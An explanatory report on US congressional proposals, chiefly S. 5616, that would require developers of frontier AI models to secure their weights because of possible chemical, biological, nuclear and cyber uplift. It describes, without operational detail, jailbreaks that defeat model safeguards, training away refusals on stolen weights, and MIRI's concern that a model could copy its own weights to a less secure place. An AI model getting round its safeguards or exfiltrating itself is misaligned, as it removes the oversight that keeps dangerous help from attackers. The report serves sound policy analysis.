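# Bills in the US Congress that link weapons-of-mass-destruction capability to the security of AI models

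## What are these proposals trying to protect, and how does Congress make such a rule?

Since 2024, members of the United States Congress have proposed several measures to protect the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models from theft, or to place those models under federal oversight. Their reason is that such a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. Some proposals would require private developers to meet a federal security standard. Others would have a government agency write advice for developers, test models before release, or control their export.

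Congress does not appear to have passed any bill that would require private developers to protect their models. In December 2025, it did enact a narrower measure, section 6601 of the annual defense authorization act. This section directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026).

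### What a thief would take

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. These numbers start out close to random. During training, a computer runs the model over huge amounts of text or other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. The finished weights contain almost everything the developer paid for. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) put the cost of a large training run at millions of dollars, "or soon billions". The weights are stored as files, which anyone who gains access can copy.

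Ordinary customers send requests to the company's servers and get answers back without ever having access to the weights. The company can therefore refuse requests, keep logs, close accounts and fix faults it discovers later. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without these controls, and can train it further so that it stops refusing. The company may not notice that the weights were copied, because the original stays in place, and it cannot recall the copy.

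Congress had an early example of a leak in Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta offered it for download to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. In a U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Meta's chief executive, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained that anyone in the world could now use it "without monitoring or oversight". They added that a company can update and control a model it keeps on its own servers far more effectively. The harms they listed included spam, fraud, malware and harassment, but not weapons. Nobody had broken into Meta, which had handed out the files itself, but the leak gave outsiders the same copy that a theft would have.

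The link to weapons comes from what a particular model can do. "CBRN" is the usual abbreviation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a model has CBRN capability, in the sense that matters here, if it gets a person further towards such a weapon than they could have got without it. Specialists call the added ability "uplift". A fact that any search engine returns gives none, whereas help in working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing might give a good deal. One bill turns this comparison into a legal test: the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which five senators introduced as S. 5616. Officials would first set a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to one of the models the bill covers. They would then design a test of how far a model's output raises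 the risk above that line. (The bill has no comparable definition of "model weights", although it would require developers to safeguard them.)

### Testing, release and security

A law on dangerous models could require different things of developers, and discussion in Congress often conflates them. It could require testing to find out whether a model gives uplift, limits on release to keep models with poor safeguards from reaching the public, or security to prevent unauthorized copying of the weights.

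None of these measures can replace another. A developer might test a model thoroughly, learn that it gives real help with a pathogen, decide never to release it, and still lose it to an intruder. The developer would know from the test how much harm the files could do in the wrong hands, but the test would not have prevented the theft. A closely guarded model may still give dangerous answers to paying customers. And if a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, creating an "open-weight" model, no one needs to steal them, so only a limit on release would have made a difference.

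The timing also differs. Alstott wanted developers to maintain security procedures "during and after the training process", because a partly trained model is already worth stealing. He separately proposed that independent assessors review a project before training, at intervals during it, and just before the model's release.

The discussion below covers the security of model weights. It covers testing and limits on release only where a bill ties them to that security, as S. 5616 does.

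### From a letter to a law

Members of Congress can propose such a rule in several forms, and only some of them can become law. The weakest is a framework, a statement of principles, usually a few pages long, that senators publish or send to colleagues. In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King sent one to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. It called for federal oversight of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The announcement from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, gave an email address for comments and a deadline of May 17. A framework has no bill number and the Senate cannot enact it, so nobody has to obey it.

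A bill is a legal text that could take effect as written. Any member may introduce one. It gets a number, beginning with "S." in the Senate or "H.R." in the House, and goes to the committee that handles its subject. Most bills never leave committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine, and the chair decides which ones get attention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). A bill introduced by a single senator therefore shows what that senator wants but is little evidence of wider support in the Senate.

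A committee-reported bill is one that a committee has met to debate and amend, in a session known as a markup, and that a majority of the committee has voted to send to the full chamber. It then joins a calendar of bills that the chamber may take up, though many never get a vote. A reported bill has no legal force unless the House and the Senate pass identical text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. Passing a bill in the Senate usually requires 60 votes to end debate.

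Sponsors of AI measures have had more success adding them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defense policy each year. Congress had enacted one for 64 fiscal years in a row by fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Because the bill nearly always passes, lawmakers attach other measures to it, and the version that became law in December 2025 runs to 1,259 pages. Kraus finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened through the NDAA. The intelligence authorization act, which sets policy for the intelligence agencies, also benefits because Congress often includes it as a division of the NDAA.

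When negotiators from the two chambers settle on the final text of a defense bill in a conference report, members vote on it as a whole and can no longer amend it. A short section on AI security that is still in the text at that point will almost certainly become law with the rest. Getting the section into the bill is harder. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House Armed Services Committee typically requires anyone offering an amendment that touches another committee's territory to bring a letter from that committee's chair giving up the right to review it. An instruction to the NSA probably fits a defense bill more easily than a rule for private companies does.

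If Congress orders an agency to write guidance, the agency must write it, but companies can ignore it. To create a security duty for developers, the law must require them to meet a standard and set a penalty for those that do not.

Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill can become law only during the Congress in which a member introduced it. After that, a sponsor has to reintroduce the proposal as a new bill with a new number. Romney introduced S. 5616 on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed about two weeks later, when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill still pending then will also lapse.

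### How the idea reached the Senate

The Senate had heard warnings about AI-enabled weapons and about theft before anyone there linked the two. Matheny (2023) testified in March 2023 as president of RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US military. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, he warned that AI might help design pathogens worse than those found in nature. He also warned that computing hardware might be stolen, but he proposed no duty to protect model weights.

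Amodei (2023), who runs the AI company Anthropic, linked biological weapons to model security in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, given in July to the Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired and on which Hawley was the senior Republican. He told the senators that models might within two or three years supply the missing steps in making a biological weapon, and that even if responsible developers put safeguards on their own models, a bad actor could steal one from a company's servers. He argued that companies at the frontier "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" in storing their models. He listed this under securing the AI supply chain, alongside chips and chip-making machines, and made testing a separate recommendation. The rule would have applied to Anthropic too, but by his account the company was already adopting such practices, so complying would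 presumably have cost it less than a competitor that was not. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators of both parties were concerned.

The request for security standards did not get as far. Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for AI legislation about six weeks later, on September 8, and Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework mainly proposed licensing companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. These companies would register with an independent oversight body, and to hold a license they would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

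The text does not mention weights, theft or cybersecurity, though a regulator might have read "risk management" broadly enough to cover server security. The senators came closest to the subject when they called for export controls, sanctions and other legal limits on the "transfer" of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Such limits restrict a company's ability to sell or share a model but do not require it to protect the model from theft.

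On September 19, a different panel, the Senate's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight, heard a proposal to require developers to secure their models against theft. The record of the hearing, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), also covers drones, quantum computers and forged video. One of the three witnesses, the RAND scientist Alstott, had worked on technology and national security at the White House. He made six recommendations, including that the makers of powerful models be required to maintain security procedures to stop the models "from being stolen or leaked". In his written testimony, he suggested applying this to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the figure later used in S. 5616. He also recommended the independent assessment, which would have the power to hold back an unsafe model, and compared it to the government's review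 of rocket launches.

No senator asked him about theft. Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, was more concerned with people getting around a model's safeguards. She said a researcher had told senators the week before that his team got Meta's AI to give instructions for a biological weapon, using $800 and a few hours' work.

The witnesses also disagreed about how strong the weapons argument was. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that the information barrier to making dangerous pathogens was "already extremely low", and that other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott thought that information was the last real barrier. He said that the builder of a nuclear bomb still has to find fissile material, whereas anyone who knows how to make a virus can use living cells to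 produce it. If Murdick was right, a stolen chatbot would add little to what an attacker could already look up. RAND was testing this at the time by comparing teams with and without AI models, but Alstott had no results to report.

Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that senators could write detailed safeguards and said he understood about half of the recommendations. He said a chief executive would start by putting somebody in charge. Asked who that should be, Alstott answered that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that none had clear responsibility for a model likely to get millions of people killed. He said Congress could give the job to an independent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's export bureau or the Department of Energy. Fifteen months later, the findings of S. 5616, a bill from Romney, Hassan and three colleagues,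 cited the hearing's testimony on extreme risks and on the government's possible lack of authority to respond.

The agencies that recur in the bills would each bring something different.

| Agency | What it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Department of Commerce | A home for a general overseer of advanced models; S. 5616 would create a review office here |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export bureau | Control over which foreign buyers may receive chips, technology or models |
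| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce | Methods of measurement, including standard tests for models |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian federal cybersecurity agency | Defensive standards for private companies; it would lead on standards for weights under S. 5616 |
| NSA | Knowledge of how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and an AI Security Center that works on protecting AI systems |
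| Department of Energy | Nuclear weapons expertise, for judging which answers from a model are dangerous |

It was unclear whether the export control agency had enough people for this work. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that the whole agency employed about 300 people. He said a single Chinese memory-chip company had reportedly assigned 800 people to work full time on finding substitutes for American technology.

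## Why would weapons capability be a reason to secure a model's weights?

Amodei sketched the argument for tying security to weapons capability when he spoke to senators in 2023. A capable model gives someone real help towards building a weapon. The developer's safeguards, such as refusals, filters and account bans, keep that help from dangerous customers, but someone who steals the weights can get around them. On this argument, the more dangerous the help is, the better the developer has to protect the weights.

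The conclusion depends on each of those steps. If a model gives no real uplift, stealing it is a commercial crime but not much of a danger to the public. If the safeguards are weak, an attacker can open an account instead of stealing the weights. If a comparable model is free to download, securing the weights protects little.

### How much does a model help?

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use stand-ins, such as exam questions on the relevant biology or laboratory work that needs similar skills. One group gets AI models and the internet, another gets only the internet, and the gap between them is the uplift. (The "baseline risk" in S. 5616 rests on the same comparison.)

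The RAND trial that was running when Alstott testified, and a similar one that OpenAI published in early 2024, found no statistically significant benefit from the models of the time. Those results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are several generations old and the participants wrote plans and answered questions rather than doing laboratory work.

Two studies from February 2026 used much stronger models and had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with AI or without. Answers produced with AI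 were 4.16 times as accurate as the others (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three of those four. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favors the novices. But the models often scored higher alone than when the novices used them, which suggests that a more practiced user would have scored higher.

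The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a working laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks that stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they had to pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

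This result is far from showing that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the tasks they failed to complete. Pooling all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI was a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times. A very large effect on beginners therefore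 looks unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

The participants' experience helps explain the gap between the two studies. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may not be able to spot the mistake.

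The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers place around a model to block dangerous answers, so the trial is a better guide to what a stolen model could do than a test of an ordinary public product would be. But the participants did not have to obtain restricted materials or set up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst case. Both studies also relied mainly on models from mid-2025, which the models of late 2026 far outperform.

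### What the developers concluded about their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a written policy that calls for stricter protection once a model reaches a stated level of capability. Both first applied their stricter biological safeguards in 2025, without waiting for proof of uplift.

Anthropic requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. These protections combine filters against misuse with stronger security for the weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) explains why Anthropic applied them to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model had this capability, but it did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and Anthropic could no longer rule the capability out.

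The security half of the package had more than 100 controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, so stealing them at a limited speed would take a long time, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft.

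OpenAI followed on July 17, 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI's policy classifies a model as "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. VentureBeat quoted a member of OpenAI's safety research team who called this the first model the company had classified as High in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence either that its model could give such help. It reasoned that its previous models had been close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could push a model past it. For security, it listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk program, but described them too generally for an outsider to judge.

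OpenAI ran its own test on novices, who were contractors with scientific training in fields other than biology. They took hour-long quizzes about making two known biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores rose from 44.7 to 50.5 percent on one quiz and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 percent on the other. OpenAI concluded that the product had no large effect. The product's safeguards were on during the test, so the result is mainly evidence about the safeguards.

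Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a closer approximation to a stolen model, a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI had adapted not to refuse requests. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes and would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. They expected that a beginner would still need practical skill, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a fairly experienced person back by months. OpenAI did not test these opinions in a laboratory.

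Both companies, then, acted because they could not rule out weapons capability. That is a more defensible basis for security than it may sound, because a developer that learns late that its model is dangerous can still add a filter, but it cannot secure a copy that has already been stolen.

In 2026, the clearest evidence of dangerous capability concerned cyberattacks. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from that year on security at AI companies, points to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the finding that such models were rapidly getting better at carrying out attacks unaided. The commentary also considers a similar jump in biology plausible within six to twelve months, though this is a forecast.

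### What theft does to the safeguards

Someone who steals a model's weights can get around each of its safeguards. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the weights, but Anthropic accepts that removing it by further training is likely to be easy. The filters are separate programs on the company's servers, so they are not in the stolen files. Account bans and reports to the police don't stop a thief because they work only on customers.

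OpenAI reported that, with training alone, the model responded safely to about 88 percent of difficult prompts from testers with doctorates in relevant fields. The filters were meant to catch the rest. Someone running a stolen copy without the filters could expect an unsafe answer to roughly one in eight such prompts, even before retraining the model.

Banning users can also stop a would-be attacker before they get enough help from the model. OpenAI believes that an attacker would have to keep pressing the model for weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic likewise thinks most of the danger comes from long, repeated exchanges, and much less from single facts. Someone who steals a copy of the model can continue those exchanges in private for as long as they like.

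Running a stolen model costs little. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. A thief may not need to remove the model's refusals, because developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse, for their own tests. OpenAI cites the risk of someone stealing such a version as one reason for its extra security controls.

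Safeguards also fail on hosted models, so people seeking help with weapons may have little reason to steal a model's weights. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses. Before the release of ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks, techniques that reliably defeat the safeguards across many dangerous questions.

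Part of the answer is that the novices were mostly using models without the new protections; only 11 percent of them used Claude Opus 4. The other part is that OpenAI patched all seven attacks, which it could do because it still ran the model. A hosted model's safeguards are imperfect, but the company can repair them. It would lose that ability over a stolen copy, though a company with poor filters has less reason to spend heavily on preventing theft.

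### RAND's five security levels

Developers and legislators who are concerned about theft still have to decide how much security is enough. The usual reference is the RAND report, which Alstott co-wrote. The team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. It then sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and described a security level (SL) to match each class.

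| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive use |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, a program against insider threats |
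| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and the cost rises steeply. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements.

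RAND's scale relates security measures to attackers, but RAND did not say which models need which level. Others must decide how much security a model's capability calls for, by judging who would steal the model and what they would do with it.

### How well the companies protect their weights

Companies do not announce which level they meet, so little is known publicly. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving on to SL3, with a few starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from around May 2026, puts the laboratories at roughly SL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from July 2026, extends the levels from weights to the methods behind a model, and says only that most frontier developers might already be implementing the lower-level measures. None of these assessments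 appears to rest on an outside inspection of the companies' systems.

If SL3 is about right, the companies can probably keep out criminals and terrorists but not a determined state. Events at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 raise some doubt about even that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a configuration error in March exposed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it, and that later that month the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had decided to keep Mythos Preview from the general public, but in April, on the day its limited release began, unauthorized users reportedly reached the model through a contractor's access. The commentary does not report that anyone copied weights in these incidents.

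The levels also rest on RAND's 2024 estimates of what each class of attacker could do. AI has since made attackers faster. According to the same commentary, the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A criminal group with good AI tools may now be able to do what only a state could do before. If so, the 2024 SL3 measures no longer give the intended protection.

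### Would a theft change much?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only some months, so a terrorist group could wait for an equivalent open model instead of stealing a closed one. On this view, theft only speeds up access that the group would get anyway. RAND itself sees no value in guarding individual copies of a model that anyone can download.

Those months can still matter a great deal. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports a UK government estimate that capability on benchmark tasks is doubling at least every four months. At that pace, a model eight months behind would be two doublings behind. A developer can also use its lead to help defenders first, as OpenAI did when it offered a version of GPT-5.5 to vetted cybersecurity specialists. A theft would shorten that head start.

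However, this reply works better for cyberattacks than for biology. A company can repair software in days, while detection systems and medical countermeasures for a new disease take far longer to build. In both cases, security delays misuse until an open-weight model reaches the same dangerous capability. After that, a duty to secure closed models does almost nothing to stop misuse.

Another doubt is whether attackers lack information at all, and Murdick and Alstott disagreed about this at the 2023 hearing. Murdick thought information was no great obstacle. The laboratory trial supports him, at least for beginners, because nearly everyone failed, with or without AI, even though both groups could use the whole internet. OpenAI also considers the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials a remaining barrier, but not an absolute one.

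The trial provides less evidence about people with some training. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, while OpenAI's experts expected graduate students and working researchers to benefit most. OpenAI took this possibility seriously, so it planned for misuse by trained biologists as well as novices. The large trials therefore leave out the people whom a stolen model might help most. The point about hands-on skill also doesn't apply to cyberattacks, where the model can do much of the work itself.

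The remaining difficulty is that those with the most use for a stolen model are not those best able to steal one. A terrorist group without scientists could gain a lot from a model's help but would struggle to break into a well-defended company. A major power can probably break in, but it already has weapons scientists, so it has less use for the model.

Anthropic based its 2025 security standard on this difference. The standard is meant to protect against terrorist organizations, criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with comparable resources, because Anthropic expected that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Anthropic said further testing should confirm this. The standard also excludes insiders who already have access to the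 systems that handle the weights. This exclusion is more questionable, because a trusted employee might not be working for a state.

The thief and the user may be different, though the reasoning assumes they are the same. A criminal gang with no interest in weapons might sell the weights or post them online, where they could spread as fast as LLaMA did. A state could lose control of its stolen copy in the same way. States may also want a model for cyberattacks, where its help could matter even to experienced state hackers.

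If a model's main danger is that it helps amateurs make weapons, the argument supports something like SL3, plus a margin for resale and leaks. Justifying the much greater expense of keeping out a major power takes a further reason, such as the model's usefulness in cyberattacks or its economic and military value. Even then, guarding the weights would not be enough, because a state with large data centers could steal the training methods and build a similar model. RAND notes that a spy can pick up some of those methods from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

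## What did the bipartisan Senate proposal require?

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a short framework. In December, joined by Maggie Hassan, they introduced a bill based on it, S. 5616. Both would have required developers of the most advanced models to protect those models from theft. The bill was far more detailed but gave the government less control over a model's release.

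### The framework and its first critics

The senators attached their framework to a U.S. Senate letter (2024) to then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and the three senators who ran the AI working group with him. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A later president could revoke that order, and the senators asked Congress to consider a permanent framework.

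The senators relied largely on official warnings and expert testimony. They quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had told another Senate committee that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could one day develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat in secret. They also cited a writer who had tricked a chatbot into explaining how to build a dirty bomb. He acknowledged that much of what he first got was already online, and the senators conceded the same about information on biological weapons. They were more worried about a single tool that gathers such information and gives it to people with no expertise. Their fear was reasonable, but the early trials by RAND and OpenAI had not found such an effect.

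The framework would have regulated a model from the purchase of computers to its release. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would have to report big purchases and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. Developers would have to notify an overseer before training a frontier model. During development, they would have to add safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or early leaks of the model. They would then need a license to release it.

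Licenses would come in tiers. The overseer might let a developer publish the weights of a low-risk model, but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use. The senators left open who the overseer should be and offered four possibilities:

- a new body drawn from several agencies, like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks;
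- the Commerce Department, using NIST and the export control bureau;
- the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and is used to handling nuclear secrets;
- an entirely new agency, on the ground that the risks did not fit any existing one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a possible threat to human survival, called the framework an excellent first step but wanted it to go further. MIRI (2024) asked for tests of whether a model might act dangerously on its own, even when its user means well. It also wanted the security standards to account for the risk that a model copies its own weights to a less secure place. It asked for outside auditors to check developers' security, because AI companies should not be "grading their own homework".

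MIRI advised regulators to treat a model whose weights will be public as if it had no safety training, because anyone with the weights can train away its refusals. It warned that theft of the weights creates the same problem. The framework's tiers would have let a regulator act on this advice by approving a model for use on the company's servers but not for download.

IBM was urging Congress to avoid both licensing and federal oversight of advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Its vice president for government affairs, Chris Padilla, argued that a large community of developers examining an open model would find more dangers than one company checking its own product. He wanted the courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause.

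Outside scrutiny does find flaws, but it works best for software that the publisher can then repair, and nobody can repair every downloaded copy of a model. Liability is also limited because it applies only after the harm, and few companies could pay for the damage from an attack on the scale the senators feared. IBM also had a commercial interest in open-source software, which it uses on its own mainframe computers.

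### What changed in the bill

When the sponsors introduced S. 5616 on December 19, Moran said they had drawn on comments from the technology industry, government and others. The bill differs from the framework on several points.

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Overseer | Four options | A new office in the Commerce Department |
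| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice |
| Before release | Developer must obtain a license | Developer runs a test and gives notice; the office may review the model and prohibit its release |
| Form of release | Tiers, from vetted customers to open source | No tiers |
| Protection of weights | Standards against leaks and theft; reporting possible | Standards led by CISA; reporting compulsory |
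| Chips and data centers | Sellers and renters report large purchases or use, and vet customers | Owners report large data centers; chip sellers and cloud companies check foreign customers |
| Penalties | None stated | Daily fines; prison for releasing a prohibited model |

The most important change was dropping the license. Instead of having to wait for government approval, a developer could release a model under S. 5616 unless the government objected, so an overworked or understaffed office would let models through by default.

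The bill does not contain the "presumption of approval" that its sponsors promised in a press release from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated the phrase. The procedure does favor release, because the office has to make a finding of risk before it can stop a model. But a legal presumption would also have helped developers in a dispute by requiring the office to overcome it with evidence, and the bill does not give them that advantage.

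### The new office and its standards

The proposal would have required the Commerce Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within 180 days. The president would choose its head, an under secretary with national security experience, subject to the Senate's approval. Eight agencies, including the Department of Energy, CISA and the NSA, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The staff would need expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. Chemistry is not on the list, although the office could add other fields.

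The bill would also have let the office hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff. The limit of 50 applies only to these special appointments, although *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, describes the office as a team of 50 technical experts.

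Most of the office's rules were due within a year of enactment. If setting up the office took the full 180 days, the new staff would have had about six months to write testing standards, customer checks, reporting procedures and regulations, and to design a national test for weapons capability. That would have been very fast for a new agency, when specialists still disagree about how to measure uplift.

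The testing standards concern red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results from a model to find its weaknesses. The office would write them with NIST, CISA and the Department of Energy. The standards could address only CBRN and cyber risks, not bias, fraud or political content. They could cover only ways to reduce those CBRN and cyber risks while the developer builds and trains the model, including the choice of training data. The office might, for example, tell developers to leave out certain papers on pathogens.

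Section 8 obliges every covered developer to implement what the bill calls "required standards" and to report on the results. Hassan's press release describes this part of the bill more mildly, as help for developers in identifying "best practices".

Before release, the developer would run a separate test, designed by the office, on the finished model, which is why the sponsors called it a "take-home test". The test had to measure whether the model's output raises CBRN or cyber risks above the baseline, and the office would mark the results against a standard rubric. The office could also demand any further material it considered necessary for a review, but the bill left the testing to developers. MacKenzie gave a different account in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, writing that the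 office itself would evaluate and test models.

MacKenzie also described the bill as a safeguard against "misalignment", meaning an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. MIRI had asked for misalignment tests, but the bill forbids the office from requiring tests for anything except CBRN and cyber risks. The office could examine other dangers only in a study for Congress every two years.

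The baseline is a person without access to any covered frontier model. If several such models were already on the market and a developer wanted to release another that was no more capable, the test could have shown a large increase in risk even though the release would change very little. The office might have taken this into account when deciding whether to prohibit the model, but the bill does not direct it to.

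### One developer's path to release

Suppose that, some years after the law takes effect, an American company called Larkfield is building a general-purpose chatbot large enough for the bill to cover. During training, Larkfield would have to follow the red-teaming and security standards and report to the office on both. It would not have to give notice before it started training.

When the chatbot is ready, Larkfield runs the official test. The results show that the model could give a chemist useful help with a nerve agent, but Larkfield's filters block most of the dangerous answers. Larkfield sends the office the results and a written notice that it intends to release the model.

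The under secretary may now start a review, but does not have to. Any review must finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. The bill does not specify what acceptance involves, so the office could delay the start of that period by repeatedly asking for a more complete notice. If the office accepts Larkfield's notice on March 1, the review must be over by the end of May, and Larkfield must hear the result within five days after that.

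The reviewers must decide whether Larkfield has done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous output and whether it has complied with the rest of the law, including the security standards. If the under secretary finds that Larkfield has not sufficiently reduced a CBRN or cyber risk that the model poses to national security, she may prohibit its release. She must then explain the decision and offer any technical feedback she considers appropriate.

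Larkfield could then improve its filters and ask for a second review, which the office could not refuse and would have to prioritize. The second review would take up to another 90 days. Or Larkfield could appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would also have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Both routes stay inside the Commerce Department. The bill provides no special appeal to a court, though it does not rule out an ordinary lawsuit.

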